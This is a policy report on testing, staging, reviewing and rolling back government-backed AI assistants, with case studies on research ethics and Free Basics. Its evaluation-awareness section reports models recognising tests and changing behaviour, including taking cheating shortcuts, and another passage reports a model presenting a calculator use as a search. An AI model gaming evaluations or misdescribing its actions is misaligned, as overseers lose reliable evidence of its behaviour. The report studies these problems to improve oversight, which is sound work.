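# Consent, staged rollout and rollback in national trials of AI assistants

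## Why a national rollout is also a test

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, or an agent that also carries out tasks for its user, such as bookings or applications. Most people who use one chose a company's product themselves. Some governments, including those of Malta and South Korea, have now begun to offer assistants to all or most of their residents. In this report, a national programme is an offer of this kind that a government makes or backs.

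Whoever launches a national rollout will normally have tested the assistant first, but they will still learn things after launch that they could not have learned before. Some failures are too rare for a test to catch, and some harms take months to develop or appear only once half a town relies on the same system. The launch is therefore a deployment test, meaning a release to real users that also shows how the system behaves and how it affects people. This is true even if nobody planned it as a test, but planning changes how much anyone learns and how many people get hurt.

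### Rare failures and unfamiliar users

Developers mostly test a model on prompts that someone wrote or selected, often the nastiest they can find. These tests are good for finding out whether a failure is possible, but poor for estimating how often it will happen in ordinary use. The most serious public attempt to estimate that frequency is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply, had a newer model write a replacement, and counted the bad replies. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For one of those releases, GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at what the model did in real use.

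The forecasts were decent. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. In the worst miss for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of the model using its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, but the real rate was 35.2. For GPT-5.4, the method also did no better on average than a forecast of no change from the previous model, though it did better on the behaviours whose rates changed most.

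OpenAI also does not expect simulation to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has only a $1-(1-10^{-7})^{10^6} \approx 0.095$ chance of containing even one case. But in a country where five million residents each have one conversation a day, the failure would happen about every second day, or about 180 times a year. Even if the simulation found no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million at 95% confidence, which would mean 15 failures a day in the same country.

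Statistical extrapolation can help estimate the risk of behaviours too rare to appear in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated for each test query the probability that it draws out a harmful behaviour. The largest of those probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behaviour over up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording a query without changing its meaning can shift the probability of a harmful answer. An estimate from one query is therefore nearly useless on its own, but estimates over many queries approximate the risk on untried queries.

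Tests run before a rollout are getting better at revealing rare failures, so an organiser who cites rarity as an excuse should have to show that these methods failed to find the problem. But the methods all assume that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask. That assumption is less safe in a national programme, which brings in people who never sought out a chatbot, asking about their pension or a school place for their child. Williams and colleagues say their forecasts hold only for the kind of traffic they sampled, and a government may not even have access to such traffic, since the companies keep it private. When the researchers replaced OpenAI's recent logs with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

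Small languages make this worse. If a language accounts for one in ten thousand of a developer's conversations, a sample of 1.3 million contains about 130 in that language. A fault that affects one in 200 of that language's conversations then has roughly an even chance of never appearing in the sample. In the country of five million where everybody speaks the language, the same fault would occur 25,000 times a day if each person had one conversation a day. Testers can partly fix this by collecting more conversations in the language, if enough exist and a person or grading software can judge the answers properly.

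### Effects that build up, and effects on other people

Each simulated conversation contains one new reply. This apparently matters little for counting bad replies, since simulating several turns did not improve the estimates in OpenAI's preliminary experiments. But over-reliance can develop even when every answer is fine, as the user gradually stops checking the answers or forgets how to do the task unaided. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) compare today's testing to a clinical trial, which examines a compound under tight control, and argue that AI also needs something like epidemiology, which follows what happens to a population afterwards. One of their examples is over-reliance, which builds up over thousands of everyday interactions and which scripted tests can miss. Their white paper promotes their own testing forum, and they argue that this gap exists more than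 they measure it. Still, it takes little data to see that a two-week test cannot show what happens in the sixth month.

Schwartz and Waters also point out that AI use affects non-users, the people who do not use the assistant themselves. For example, if 1% of claimants use an assistant to help them appeal against benefit decisions, the appeals office's workload hardly changes, but if 60% do, the queue may lengthen for everyone, including claimants who write their appeals by hand. A pilot with a few thousand volunteers scattered across the country would not reveal this, because the effect depends on the share of people in one queue who use the assistant.

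Agents raise a further difficulty because they change things outside the conversation. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated tests of customer-service agents at the digital bank Nubank, in which imitations replaced any tool that would alter a record. The tests caught real faults before customers met them, but did not examine side effects or how the bank's own systems behaved. Williams and colleagues point out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems can cause the damage the test was meant to predict. They built imitation tools so convincing that another model, asked to pick the real run from a pair, chose the fake 49.5% of the time. That result came from programming work inside OpenAI, with copies of the relevant code available. A ministry would need an equally faithful copy of its booking and benefits systems.

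### Models that recognise a test

Another reason to doubt results from before release is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. This concern has grown quickly. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results may not show how it will behave after release.

AI models' ability to recognise tests is well documented. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, against 5.4% of real conversations, largely because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of AISI's pre-release tests,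 Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within months.

It is much less clear how the recognition affects behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post based on a couple of days' work, reports a tentative result from a task built to tempt the model into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, and in 7% when the prompt included a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's own audits linked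 such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, and complains that the company gave little indication of the direction or size of the change in those choices.

Models may not behave better when they suspect a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI and found that all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test did make a difference, and a false purpose shifted results in the opposite direction from the true one. The models and tasks differed from peralice's, so the two findings can both be right. Together they leave an organiser unsure of the direction of the error, and so unable to correct for it as they could for a known bias.

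Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. This method hides the test best, but it works less well for very rare failures and new kinds of user.

### The case for gradual release, and the objection

OpenAI practices iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and learning from how each is used. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives three reasons for this: developers learn about safety and misuse, society gets time to adapt, and people receive the benefits. The company at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It later came to see progress as continuous, with lessons from each system carrying over to the next. Looking back on GPT-3, OpenAI said that real-world deployment had taught it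 things it could not have learned otherwise.

It is hard to dispute that developers learn from releasing a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed and that appeared in use, after which it paused access and improved both the tests and the safeguards. It concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so testing has to be combined with limited, monitored release and the ability to pause or go back. But that release was internal and to a limited group, so it is good evidence for starting small and watching closely, and hardly evidence for starting with a whole country. The word "gradual" can also mislead, because even a modest change to a model may reach millions of people overnight.

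The objection is that the public carries risks it did not choose. An opinion piece in The Hill imagines a drug company announcing that it will deal with its product's known dangers by letting people take it and get a feel for it. No one would accept that, the writer says, because drug companies have to make the case for safety and effectiveness before general sale. The comparison is a little weaker than it seems, because regulators also keep learning about rare side effects after a drug reaches the market. But drugs first go through a series of smaller trials with volunteers, and somebody other than the manufacturer decides whether to approve them. An AI rollout could copy both safeguards, though neither does much for non-users, who cannot avoid the risk by declining the product.

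### Van de Poel's conditions for experimental technology

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, offers a way to judge such a release without banning it or approving it without scrutiny. He calls a technology experimental if there is too little operational experience with it to assess its social benefits and risks straightforwardly. Google Glass, the camera-equipped spectacles, was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a known design is not. A technology can also be experimental in only some of its effects. After fifty years of nuclear power, society knows a lot about running reactors but very little about storing waste for 10,000 years. By this standard, a chatbot that office workers use to draft letters is becoming ordinary, but the same chatbot filing benefit claims for a whole population is experimental.

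The framework responds to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know its effects, and by the time they know the effects, it is so entrenched that changing it is hard. Van de Poel proposes introducing the technology step by step, watching for effects, and adjusting.

Informed consent is a free, revocable agreement by someone who has been told, and has understood, what is done and what the risks are. Van de Poel thinks it fits new technologies badly because organisers may be unable to identify everyone affected, any one person could veto a large public benefit, and the information a sensible person would want may not exist yet. He therefore derives 16 conditions from the four principles of medical ethics.

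| Principle | What the conditions require |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm (1–7) | Organisers first use up other reasonable ways of learning about risks and benefits. They monitor data and risks while respecting privacy, are able and willing to adapt or stop, contain risks as far as reasonably possible, scale up deliberately, keep the set-up flexible so that society does not get locked in, and avoid experiments that undermine resilience. |
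| Doing good (8–9) | It is reasonable to expect social benefits, and it is clear who is responsible for setting up, running, monitoring, evaluating, adapting and stopping the experiment. |
| Respecting autonomy (10–13) | The people in the experiment know about it, can influence it and can withdraw from it. Democratically legitimised bodies approve it. |
| Sharing burdens fairly (14–16) | Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or particularly benefit. Hazards and benefits fall fairly. Harm is reversible or, where it is not, those harmed receive compensation. |

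Van de Poel holds that each condition binds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and he expects the list to be revised with experience. He concedes that collective approval (condition 11) can let a majority sacrifice a minority, so he adds conditions on influence, withdrawal and fairness. The withdrawal condition (13) is probably the weak point for AI assistants. A user can close the app, but the woman in the appeals queue has nothing to withdraw from, so the other conditions have to protect her.

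The framework contains no numbers, so organisers have to decide how many people should go first and how much harm is too much. The usual tools are stages, gates, stop rules and rollback. A stage is a limited release to a set number of people, say 10,000 residents of one town. A gate is a written test that the programme must pass before the next stage. For example, caseworkers might have to find fewer than an agreed number of errors in a sample of the assistant's answers about benefits. A stop rule, also called a kill criterion, is a threshold, written before launch, that requires organisers to pause or end the rollout if it is crossed. Unlike a gate, it can apply on any day. Rollback means returning users to an earlier version, or withdrawing the assistant or a feature, after release, as OpenAI did with an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. Without these tools, the launch is an experiment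 mostly in name. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, an article on biofuels, similarly says that an experiment explicitly aims at learning, and that the word suggests that someone can stop or adjust it, or that people can leave.

### What changes when the state makes the offer

A company's assistant attracts customers who want one, while a government's also reaches people who are older, busier or less interested. These people may take the government's offer as official assurance that the assistant is safe. They are probably less able to spot a wrong answer, and less is known about how people like them use assistants.

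Links to public services raise the stakes of each error. A chatbot that gets a film's release date wrong wastes a minute of someone's time, but one that misstates the deadline for a disability claim may cause someone to lose months of income. If the chatbot files the claim itself, any error stays in a government record, and rolling back the software will not correct it. Responsibility is also split between the ministry that runs the service and the company that supplies the model. The company may change the model every few weeks, so residents may not be using the version that passed the gate. Condition 9 requires a clear answer about who checks for this mismatch.

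Whether people can freely refuse an assistant also depends on their alternatives. Someone who dislikes a commercial assistant can use another one, or none. But if the ministry has shortened its counter hours because the assistant now answers most questions, a resident who exercises her formal right to withdraw has to put up with a worse service.

A government is better placed than a company to meet Condition 11, which is approval by democratically legitimised bodies. It can turn to a parliament, whereas a company usually launches on its own authority. But the government also announced the programme and wants it to succeed, which is a good reason to have someone else examine the plan.

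## Deciding whether the rollout is research and who must review it

How a national programme is classified largely determines whether anyone outside the ministry has to review the plan. An ethics board normally has to approve research on people before it starts, but a product launch or policy change often needs no outside approval, even if the same residents get the same assistant on the same day. Classifying the trial is therefore the first decision, and the organisers often make it themselves.

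The distinction between research and practice comes from medicine. A doctor should treat each patient for the patient's own good, while a researcher also wants knowledge that will help other people and may accept some risk to the patient to get it. An outside board reviews research to guard against that conflict. A national programme is both practice and research, because the ministry wants to serve residents and also to find out whether the assistant works.

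### The American definition of research

The Common Rule is the US federal policy that protects people in research. Its current text, *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Testing, evaluation and parts of a service programme can qualify. The rule applies only if the research involves human subjects, meaning living people about whom an investigator gathers information by interacting with them or changing their surroundings, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses.

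Most of the difficulty comes from the term "generalizable knowledge", which the revised rule does not define. Each institution therefore has to supply its own definition, as Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College notes in its guidance. A ministry that opens a benefits chatbot to everyone, counts the complaints and fixes the faults is probably just managing its service. If it gives the chatbot to half its offices by lottery to learn whether chatbots speed up claims in general, it is doing research. The same lottery may not be research if the ministry only wants to decide whether to keep this particular chatbot. Randomising alone may not turn an evaluation into research, according to *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, a comparison of trials in technology and medicine. The ministry could therefore change the classification by describing its purpose more narrowly, without changing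 anything that happens to residents.

The rule applies only to research that a participating federal department conducts, supports or regulates, so a company testing its own product with its own money is normally outside it. The programmes of Malta and South Korea are also outside it unless the US government is involved, and those countries' own laws apply instead. Heads of federal departments make the final decision on whether the rule covers an activity.

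### The exemption for public benefit programmes

Even a trial that is clearly research may be exempt from review. One exemption, 45 CFR 46.104(d)(5), covers projects that a federal department conducts, supports or approves in order to study or improve public benefit or service programmes. It expressly includes the procedures for obtaining benefits, which a claims chatbot would change. The department must list the project publicly before the research starts, but the exemption does not require an independent reviewer to weigh the risks.

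The exemption goes back to *Exemption of Certain Research and Demonstration Projects From Regulations* (1983), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS argued that state and federal officials already reviewed these projects thoroughly, so an ethics board only added cost and delay. It also argued that these officials changed eligibility and payments all the time, with or without a study. In 1976, in *Crane v. Mathews*, a court had ruled that a trial of charges for patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, could not continue until an ethics board reviewed it.

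HHS received about 50 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed and most from groups representing people on benefits. The best objection came from a presidential commission on research ethics, which argued that official review duplicates an ethics board's work only if the reviewers include people independent of the programme's managers. The commission wanted to keep ethics review for any study that reduced someone's benefits. HHS refused because many of the projects, if not most, could count as reducing benefits in some way, which seems a better reason to keep review than to drop it. HHS did bar federal money for any project it found dangerous unless each participant consented in writing, but the exemption's current text doesn't include that condition.

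HHS guidance, written for an earlier version of the rule, sets four criteria for qualifying. The programme must deliver a public benefit or service, a specific federal statute must authorise the project, no statute may require ethics review, and the project must not significantly invade participants' bodies or privacy. A government chatbot for disability claims would probably meet the first criterion. A free general-purpose assistant for every resident is a harder case, since it may count as a public service only because the government calls it one. The privacy criterion could exclude both, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a trial might store all of it. An agency could reply that this criterion appears only in the old guidance.

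The exemption generally does not cover programmes funded by a state or city, as the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) tells its researchers. The likely results for four versions of a chatbot trial are as follows.

| Trial | Is it research under the Common Rule? | Must an ethics board review it? |
|---|---|---|
| A federal agency offers a claims chatbot to everyone and fixes faults as complaints arrive | Probably not | No |
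| The same agency assigns the chatbot to half its offices by lottery, to learn whether such tools work | Yes | Probably not, if a statute authorises the project and the agency lists it first |
| A city runs the lottery with its own money and a university evaluates it | It meets the definition, but without federal involvement the rule may not apply | Only if the university's policy or local law requires it |
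| A company compares two versions of its assistant on its own users | It may meet the definition, but the rule normally does not apply | No |

In none of these cases does the answer depend on how much harm the chatbot could do.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

The best-known example of the gap between company and university rules is *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), a study of 689,003 Facebook users. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock tested whether the emotions in friends' posts affect people's own emotions. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some containing negative words from another. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being hidden each time a user viewed the News Feed, the page where users see their friends' posts, but it remained on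 the friend's own page. Facebook also hid a similar share of posts at random from two control groups.

The effects were tiny, at most about 0.02 standard deviations. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in users' own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. These are averages, and the researchers measured only the words that people posted, so the study cannot show whether a few users who were already depressed did much worse.

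Facebook did not tell the users about the experiment. The researchers wrote that all users had given informed consent by agreeing to the company's data use policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked at the time, decided that its ethics programme did not cover the project because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. But according to the paper, all three researchers had designed the study.

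After a public outcry, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, noted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule, and that the rule did not prevent the researchers from using the data. He was still concerned that Facebook's practices might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. No ethics board had examined what happened to the users, though every party could cite a rule it had followed.

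A national programme could easily repeat this if the supplier varied the assistant's behaviour as routine product development, the ministry received summary figures, and a university analysed them. In a later test of vaccination adverts, *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability*, the researchers did go to an ethics board, which found the study exempt. They sought no consent because Meta, Facebook's parent company, ran the adverts and gave them only aggregate figures. That was probably reasonable for adverts, but an assistant can mislead someone about a benefit claim even when the researchers see only aggregate figures.

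### The Nairobi water trial

In Nairobi, a public utility ran the service, and the possible harm was much greater. *Enforcing Payment for Water and Sanitation Services in Nairobi's Slums* (Coville, Galiani and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of ways to get customers to pay their bills. The utility had lent property owners the money for water and sewer connections. More than half of these owners had yet to make a payment, according to the World Bank's *Turning pipe dreams into reality*, which describes the planned trial.

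The researchers tested two measures. In one, utility staff visited customers and encouraged them to pay. In the other, landlords received notices threatening disconnection, and the utility cut off those who still did not pay. The lottery put 299 compounds, each a group of homes sharing a connection, into the enforcement group. The utility disconnected 97 of them, some for up to nine months, according to Devex's *A new research experiment in Kenya raises questions about ethics* (2020). This cut off water to tenants as well as to the landlords who owed the money.

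Enforcement had a large effect on payment, but the visits had none. In the 2021 revision, retitled *Financing Municipal Water and Sanitation Services in Nairobi's Informal Settlements*, Coville and colleagues also report no effect on access to water. This is hard to reconcile with nine months of disconnection, but an average over all the compounds can hide what happened in the third of them that lost their supply.

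The paper caused an outcry on social media, where critics objected that poor people had lost their water for the sake of research. Three of the researchers replied that the utility had asked the World Bank for help with payment and already planned to disconnect more customers in these areas. New Frame, a South African news outlet, thought it unclear whether the utility would have made substantial disconnections anyway. The original paper gives some reason to doubt that it would have, since it starts from the premise that utilities are reluctant to cut people off for fear of political consequences. Even if the utility already had a policy of disconnecting customers, the trial may have helped to put it into effect.

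*When economists shut off your water* (Africa Is a Country, 2023) shows that the anger lasted. Residents describe having salty water or none at all for months or even years, while the utility kept demanding loan payments. One man complained that "you pay for air". These failures bear on whether enforcement was fair, even though the trial did not cause all of them. Reviewers should have asked whether the utility was supplying water before asking how best to make people pay for it.

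A national programme should have evidence of what the government would have done without the trial. If a ministry says it was going to close its benefit counters anyway, it should be able to produce a dated decision and a budget from before the researchers arrived.

### Whether people object to experiments as such

Public anger might mean that people dislike experiments in general, or only what these two experiments did. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argues that people often accept either of two untested policies when everyone gets it, but object to an experiment that compares them. For example, Pearson Education drew criticism for randomly assigning schools to versions of its software with or without encouraging messages. Apparently nobody had complained when every student got the version without them.

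Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director printed it on doctors' badges, others that the director put it on posters, and others that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other. Rated for appropriateness from 1 to 5, the badge scored 3.93, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. The researchers found the same pattern, usually weaker, for subjects including retirement plans and self-driving cars, but not for basic income. In the four experiments with coded comments, 18% of those who read about a trial complained that nobody had informed or asked the people in it. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy made that complaint, though the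 policies did not involve consent either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (*Experimentation Aversion*, 2019) think much of the aversion to experiments that Meyer and colleagues reported is a statistical mistake. Suppose 5% of people object to bonuses for teachers and a different 5% object to extra holidays. A trial of both may then upset 10%, even if nobody minds experiments. They therefore compare the trial with the policy each person likes least. Meyer and colleagues had asked each participant about only one option, so this comparison had to be estimated by pairing answers from different participants. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiment and 3.44 for the worse policy, and the aversion disappeared. They also thought the hospital scenario was unfair, because the director appeared to withhold a known safety measure from some patients only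 in the trial version.

*Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019) reports six studies of how people judge corporate experiments. Participants who accepted every policy in an experiment also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception or lacked consent. When they rejected a policy, they also rejected the experiment, but less strongly than the policy itself. In Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn applies this to Facebook, arguing that its mistake was to show people sadder posts and that users would have minded even more if it had done that to everyone.

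Meyer's group addressed the main statistical objection in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), which had 1,955 participants rate both policies and the trial. In four of five scenarios, the trial scored lower than participants' own least favourite policy. About 24% objected to the trial but to neither policy. But 37% ranked the trial best of the three options, so opinion was more divided than hostile.

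Researchers still dispute how far experiment aversion extends. Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis found it when they repeated one of the original studies exactly, but mostly did not when they changed the wording and the questions, according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the altered versions changed too many things at once to show which change mattered.

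Real decisions about experiments can differ from moral judgments about them. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked Germans about a programme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. In one group, 39% judged an experiment the most moral option. In a different group, whose votes could determine what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment, as did 67% of 75 policy experts. These voters were choosing for other people, and some could earn money by predicting the results, so the study cannot show how the households felt.

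Some aversion to experiments seems real, but it affects a minority and depends heavily on how the trial is described. Objectionable policies are the bigger problem. Cutting off someone's water is objectionable even if the people affected are chosen at random. A trial of two decent chatbots would probably survive public scrutiny if the organisers explained it openly. It would be worse for a nervous government to launch one untested chatbot for everybody, which would avoid complaints about experimenting on people and, under many rules, ethics review.

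### Policy equipoise

A trial that the public accepts can still be unfair to the people in it. In medicine, a common test of fairness is clinical equipoise, which requires that experts genuinely disagree about which treatment is better. The philosopher Douglas MacKay has adapted this test to government as policy equipoise. It compares each arm of a trial, meaning each option people may receive, with the best proven policy that is morally permissible and practical for the government to provide and sustain. Experts must either reasonably disagree about whether the arm is more effective than that policy, or know that it is.

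This changes the argument about the Nairobi trial. In *Enforcing Payment for Water Services*, MacKay asks what standard of care residents should have received without the trial. If the utility's existing practice sets that standard, the researchers' defence works, provided the disconnections would have happened anyway. Under policy equipoise, that defence is not enough, because existing practice may be wrong. Critics hold that residents have a moral claim to water, and if that claim holds even when they cannot pay, the disconnection arm fails that test. The researchers' best reply is that never disconnecting anyone might leave many people with less water, because, as Coville and colleagues point out, unpaid bills force utilities to ration it.

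In a trial of an assistant, the principle permits a comparison group that keeps the present service, as long as experts really disagree about whether the assistant improves on it. It does not permit closing the counters in half the towns if experts already know that some claimants cannot manage without them. Nor does it permit giving one group a version with weaker safeguards when the better version costs the same.

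The equipoise principle has gaps. A ministry could choose experts who already favour the assistant. Experts may also disagree about the average effect while agreeing that the assistant will be worse for blind users or speakers of a small language, so reviewers should apply the test to those groups separately. Even when equipoise holds, the trial still needs consent unless it meets the separate conditions under which a board may waive it.

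### Choosing a reviewer

The obvious candidates are an ethics board, a regulator and the legislature, and a large programme probably needs all of them.

An ethics board is best at examining the plan for a particular trial. Under the Common Rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, the board must have at least five members, including one from outside the institution, and nobody with a conflict of interest may take part in a review. The board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. Officials may stop a study the board has approved, but they cannot approve one it has refused. The board can also send an observer, and it can suspend a study after unexpected serious harm.

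Researchers also need the board's approval before they change a study, except to remove an immediate hazard. This may be the board's most useful power over AI assistants. A supplier that replaces the model every few weeks would have to submit each replacement for approval first, although one experienced board member could approve minor changes quickly.

But under the Common Rule, boards consider mainly the risks to research subjects and should not weigh the long-range effects of applying the results, such as effects on public policy. If a chatbot helps its users write appeals, a board could approve it without considering the longer queue for non-users. Board members may also know little about testing AI models. They can invite specialists to advise them, but the specialists cannot vote.

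A regulator can cover those gaps, because its authority need not depend on whether the rollout is research. It needs access to the conversation logs (with privacy protection) and the supplier's test results, and notice of every model change. It should also track what happens outside the app, such as waiting times at the appeals office. Above all, it must be able to order a pause without permission from the ministry or the supplier, which will be hard if it reports to the minister in charge of the programme.

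Only a legislature can decide on the public's behalf whether to run the programme at all, a decision required by van de Poel's condition on democratic approval. It can set the purpose and budget, require the ministry to publish bad results, fund compensation and fix a date on which the programme ends unless members renew it. But it is far too slow to deal with a faulty update. The sensible arrangement is for the legislature to authorise the programme, an ethics board to approve the plan for each stage, and the regulator to hold the power to stop it. Where the law does not require an ethics board, the legislature can require one in the programme's statute.

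A programme can have all of these reviewers and still be reviewed in name only. One warning sign is that the reviewers run the programme, as the 1983 exemption allowed. Another is that they look only at the data the researchers will receive, and never at what the supplier will do to users. Organisers may also avoid the question of whether a launch is research by calling it a pilot or a service improvement, a complaint critics made about a large malaria vaccine pilot in Africa.

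Reviewers can hardly refuse a rollout if the minister has already announced the launch date or the supplier's contract imposes a penalty for delay.

The simplest way to check whether a panel is reviewing a rollout properly is to ask for its records. Under the Common Rule, a board's minutes must show how many members voted each way and why the board required changes or refused a study. A panel for a national programme should publish the same information. If it has reviewed several stages and cannot point to a single change it required, its reviews are probably superficial.

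## Setting the terms of a free service: what happened with Free Basics

Reviewers also need to see the terms of the offer before launch, while the government can still change them. Someone has to decide which company supplies the assistant, what that company may do with people's conversations, and what happens when the free period ends. These questions are easy to neglect when a service is free, because residents seem to have nothing to lose.

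Free Basics is probably the most instructive case. It was a Facebook programme that gave mobile customers in more than 60 countries free access to a limited set of websites. India's regulator examined the terms only after the service had started, then banned such offers. Free Basics did not involve AI, but since 2025 companies have offered Indians free AI subscriptions, two of them through mobile operators.

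### How the service worked

Zero-rating means that a mobile operator doesn't charge customers for the data they use on certain online services. Normally, a megabyte costs the same whatever website it comes from.

Free Basics was the main product of Internet.org, Facebook's project to bring more people online. It included free access to Facebook's own social network. *Can Facebook Connect the Next Billion?* (2017), a study by Global Voices, an international network of writers and digital rights researchers, lists AccuWeather, BBC News and Wikipedia among the other free services.

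*Inside the Walled Garden*, by Sen, Ahmad and colleagues, describes how Free Basics handled traffic. When a user opened the app or the Free Basics website, her phone sent its request to a Facebook proxy, a server that passes traffic between a phone and a website. If the page was on Facebook's approved list, a second Facebook proxy fetched it from the website, and the page travelled back the same way. For a test phone in Pakistan, the first proxy was usually in Frankfurt and the second in Sweden or Oregon. Because everything went through the proxies, mobile operators could identify the traffic they should not charge for.

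To join, website owners had to rebuild their sites to Facebook's technical rules and then apply to Facebook for approval. The rules barred rich multimedia and JavaScript, the code behind most interactive pages, so that sites would work on basic phones. Facebook also checked approved sites regularly and admitted only pages that visitors could reach by links from the homepage. Facebook carried the traffic through its proxies, which kept copies of images even when the researchers had set their site to disallow this, so requests for those images never reached the site. Mobile operators paid for the data.

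### India's consultation and Facebook's campaign

Facebook launched the service in India in 2015 with one operator, Reliance Communications (a separate company from Reliance Jio, which later offered free AI subscriptions). Critics, including some of India's leading technology entrepreneurs, said it violated net neutrality, the principle that the whole internet should be available to everyone on equal terms.

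On 9 December 2015, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) opened a consultation on whether operators could charge different prices for data from different websites. TRAI asked Reliance to put Free Basics on hold until it had decided, as Governance Now's *TRAI receives 18.72 lakh responses on net neutrality* reports. By then, Facebook had a service to defend and could reach millions of Indians directly. That month, it ran a campaign called Save Free Basics, which encouraged its users to send the regulator a prepared email of support, according to Mobile World Live.

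The regulator received about 1.87 million responses. According to The Better India, its chairman, R.S. Sharma, said that 1.4 million comments from Facebook's users followed a standard template and that the consultation was not an opinion poll. Most individual comments did not answer the regulator's questions. Sharma planned to email respondents asking them to reply again with their reasons, but the regulator had only a phone number for some of them.

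On 18 January 2016, the regulator wrote to Facebook that the company's campaign threatened to turn the consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll". It also objected to Facebook's "self-appointed spokesmanship", since users had not authorised the company to speak for them collectively. According to The Hindu, Facebook replied that the users' support was "highly relevant" to the debate and that it had tried to cooperate with the regulator.

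Facebook had a point, because the people who would use a service should have a say in whether it continues. But sending a ready-made email is little evidence that someone has considered the alternatives. An AI assistant could make this problem worse. If a regulator proposed to pause a national programme, the supplier could contact every user through the assistant, which could help each of them write a different letter, so the regulator would see no shared template.

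### The ban and the regulator's reasons

The regulator, TRAI, announced its decision on 8 February 2016. Its *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* (2016) forbids operators from varying the price of data according to its content. Operators may not do this indirectly either, for example by refunding customers for data used on a favoured site. The ban also covers the government when it acts as a service provider.

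The ban has a few exceptions. Operators may cut prices for emergency services or during a grave public emergency, if they report this within seven working days. Closed networks that don't use the internet are exempt, unless an operator uses one to evade the ban. Operators may give away a limited amount of data if customers can use it anywhere on the internet. Customers who had already bought a forbidden package could keep it until it expired, for up to six months.

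TRAI's argument about the internet's design is the least convincing of its reasons. An operator is at one edge of the internet and depends on many other networks to deliver data, so TRAI feared that letting operators price by content could compromise the whole architecture. But it isn't obvious why a discount on a customer's bill would damage networks elsewhere.

The arguments about newcomers are better. Most Indians were not yet online, so many would get their idea of the internet from whatever an operator had chosen to include. Supporters of zero-rating expected these users to discover the benefits of the internet and then pay for full access. TRAI asked how people who could not afford data would manage this. That is a good objection to the supporters' prediction, but it also counts against the ban, because those same people would lose the free sites and still be unable to pay for the others.

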